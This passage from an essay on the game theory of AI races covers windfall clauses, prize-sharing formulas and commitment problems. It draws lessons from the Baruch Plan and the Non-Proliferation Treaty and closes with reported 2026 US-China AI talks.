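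In this deal, the laggard lets the leader win the main prize and accepts the harm that follows. In the case above, the leader makes a discovery in 40% of periods and one discovery in ten produces transformative AI, so the deal lasts 25 periods on average. A laggard that discounts the future may think that delay makes the deal worthwhile. But older discoveries would be poor compensation if the laggard thought the technology was a few months away and expected the leader to crush it. The model also leaves out sabotage and war, which might let the laggard demand more.

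### Windfall clauses

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, a promise by AI companies to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader cuts its safety just enough to stay ahead.

The clause makes losing less painful, because the losers also value the good causes that receive the money. A laggard then has less reason to skimp on precautions, so the leader can take more of them and still win. The clause applies only if every competitor signs it, so nobody has to give up profits alone.

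In the earlier case, the leader is ahead by 0.2, its rival considers defeat as bad as disaster, and the leader runs an 80% risk of disaster. If both companies consider donating the whole prize half as bad as disaster, then under the model's formulas, promising to donate 89% of the winnings lets the leader remove the risk completely. On a scale where 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping everything, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.56 and its rival's from 0 to 0.44. The leader is better off even though it gives away most of the prize, because it previously had only a 20% chance of enjoying it.

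A leader that is far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause gains nothing by signing. As in most of Stafford and Trager's cases, it has a reason to share only if a rival is close behind. But companies can also gain by signing before they know who is ahead. In one case with two companies, both would gain from promising to donate everything, as long as they considered this no more than about 40% as bad as disaster. With more competitors, they would accept even less attractive causes, because the race would be more dangerous without the clause.

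These payoffs have no curvature either, but we can use the running example to add some. Suppose the winner shares the 2,000 units directly with the loser, a disaster leaves both with 1, and the leader is again ahead by 0.2. The table shows how much the loser must be guaranteed for the leader to be able to take full precautions and still win.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster if the loser gets 200 | 22% | 68% | 100% |
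| Loser's share that makes full safety possible | 889 | 371 | 5 |

A risk-neutral leader would gladly give up the 889 units, because it would keep 1,111 for certain instead of taking a 22% chance of 1,800. As both sides become more risk-averse, the necessary share shrinks. At γ = 2, the loser needs far less than the 200 units it expects anyway.

### How much of the prize to share

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates a percentage for a race in which each side must decide when to deploy a dangerous AI system. Let V be the value of the system if it is safe, π the probability that it is safe, D the harm to each side if it isn't, and I the cost of deploying it. The loser receives a share S of V. Each side deploys once leading is worth more than following, which happens when V reaches

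I / ((1 − 2S) × π).

The harm D doesn't appear in this formula because both sides suffer it whoever deploys. A planner who counted the harm to both would wait until V reached (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π. The competitors wait just as long if the loser's share is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

Suppose that deployment costs 100 and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each side would lose 1,000. Without sharing, the competitors deploy when the system is worth about 111. The planner would wait until it was worth 333, and giving the loser of the race a third of the prize makes the competitors wait that long too. If each side would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, the necessary share rises to about 48%. It always stays below half, because with an equal split the loser would receive as much as the winner without paying to deploy, so neither side would ever deploy.

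Both sides in this model are risk-neutral, so the case for sharing doesn't depend on diminishing marginal value. But it does depend on each side thinking that the other would be equally careful. The paper shows that a side which trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to go first. If a catastrophe is a loss of 10,000, and a side thinks one is two percentage points more likely if its rival leads, then leading is worth an extra 200 to that side, which is more than the cost of deploying. It would go first even if the prize were divided equally, because sharing the prize wouldn't remove its fear that a careless rival will kill everyone.

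### Why a promise to share may fail

Most of these arrangements require the leader to hand over part of the prize after winning. By then the loser may be unable to force payment, which is the commitment problem again. Bova and colleagues describe the windfall clause as credible because companies rarely want to abandon it when they learn who is ahead. This is reassuring about companies' behavior during the race, but it doesn't show that the winner will pay afterwards. Bova and colleagues acknowledge O'Keefe and colleagues' concern that a company with windfall profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

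The leader's caution can make its promise to share more believable if the losing rival keeps some power to retaliate. Suppose the leader has promised an equal split but could try to seize all 2,000 units, at some risk of a disaster that leaves it with 1. A risk-neutral leader would break the promise if the risk was below 50%. With logarithmic utility the risk would have to be below 9%, and at γ = 2 below about 1 in 2,000. So even a very weak rival could deter a very cautious leader from breaking its promise.

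But if the rival can do nothing, any leader that prefers more to less gains by taking everything. Drexler's argument about abundance implies that a leader with diminishing marginal value gains very little by doing so, but the loser would still have to rely on the leader's goodwill.

Knowledge sharing avoids this problem by keeping the loser capable, but the same knowledge may help it attack. If sharing raised the laggard's chance of a successful attack from 30% to 50%, the smallest offer that prevents an attack would rise from 301 units to about 500 for a risk-neutral laggard. With logarithmic utility, it would rise from 7.9 to 32, and at γ = 2 from 1.43 to 2. A leader facing cautious rivals can make the larger offer fairly easily, but one facing a risk-neutral rival may find that each concession increases the size of the next one it has to make.

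Each side also has to check what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager consider a laggard that accepts the leader's knowledge while secretly doing its own research. In some cases the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. In other cases the laggard has no reason to cheat, even though the leader can't see its research, because accidents would do too much harm or the final breakthrough is too far away.

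If the leader hides its discoveries, the two sides can replace the usual deal with a fixed schedule, in which the leader hands over one discovery every few periods. This can work, but bad luck can end it. If the leader makes no progress for long enough, it has nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this apart from cheating.

Better monitoring has a drawback near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that reliable information will calm both sides while neither is close to finishing. But a laggard that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system. The paper therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize sharing, so that the laggard has less reason to fear its rival's win. This works only if the laggard believes it will receive its share.

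### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed to share control of nuclear technology while it was the only country with the bomb. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, inspect and license the rest, and help countries use atomic energy peacefully. No country could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones, but only after the control system was working.

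The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks, and work out the controls later. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement, the plan went no further.

Each side had reason to distrust the order of steps the other proposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans had then decided to keep them, the Soviets would have lost their secrecy and perhaps years of work. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before it could check whether anyone else was building them.

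The Soviet Union was also only three years from its first test. In Stafford and Trager's model, a laggard this close may prefer to keep racing even when the leader's offer is sincere. The comparison is loose because the United States already had its bomb and was offering control as well as knowledge. Historians also disagree about whether either government wanted an agreement.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

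Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which shares knowledge but leaves most of the control with the countries that already had it. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while the others agreed not to acquire any and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid the spread of nuclear weapons. Many countries without such weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of the objectors could develop nuclear weapons within a decade. The superpowers responded by revising the draft to protect and promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Under Article III, inspections must not hamper economic or technological development, and Article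 IV commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful purposes. The UN General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968.

This fits the model's condition on the gap fairly well. The superpowers made concessions because several countries were close to building a bomb, and most of those countries were still far enough from one to accept. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Civilian help is only one possible reason for this restraint. Many countries also rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, and the historian Dane Swango denies that the United States meant the treaty as a trade of civilian technology for restraint.

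Shared knowledge can also arm a rival. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most major suppliers then began to require countries to join non-proliferation agreements before receiving help. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of those studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

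AI may be harder to divide in this way. A country can run an ordinary power reactor without enriching uranium or separating plutonium itself, so nuclear inspectors can look for those activities. But an AI model that speeds up medical research might also speed up research on better AI. The leader would have to find knowledge valuable enough to satisfy its rivals but of little help in overtaking it.

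### What the United States and China are discussing

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin talks on advanced AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November. The talks are to cover the technology's risks and benefits, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

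US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, the week before the two presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen. He expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

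Bessent's description includes no division of the profits from AI, no transfer of the most advanced technology, no joint control over either country's projects, no limits on development and no inspections to enforce such limits. Exchanging testing methods is a modest form of knowledge sharing that a leader can easily accept, because the leader also gains if its rival has fewer accidents. The incident channel might stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But neither measure gives the country that finishes second any assurance about what it will receive.
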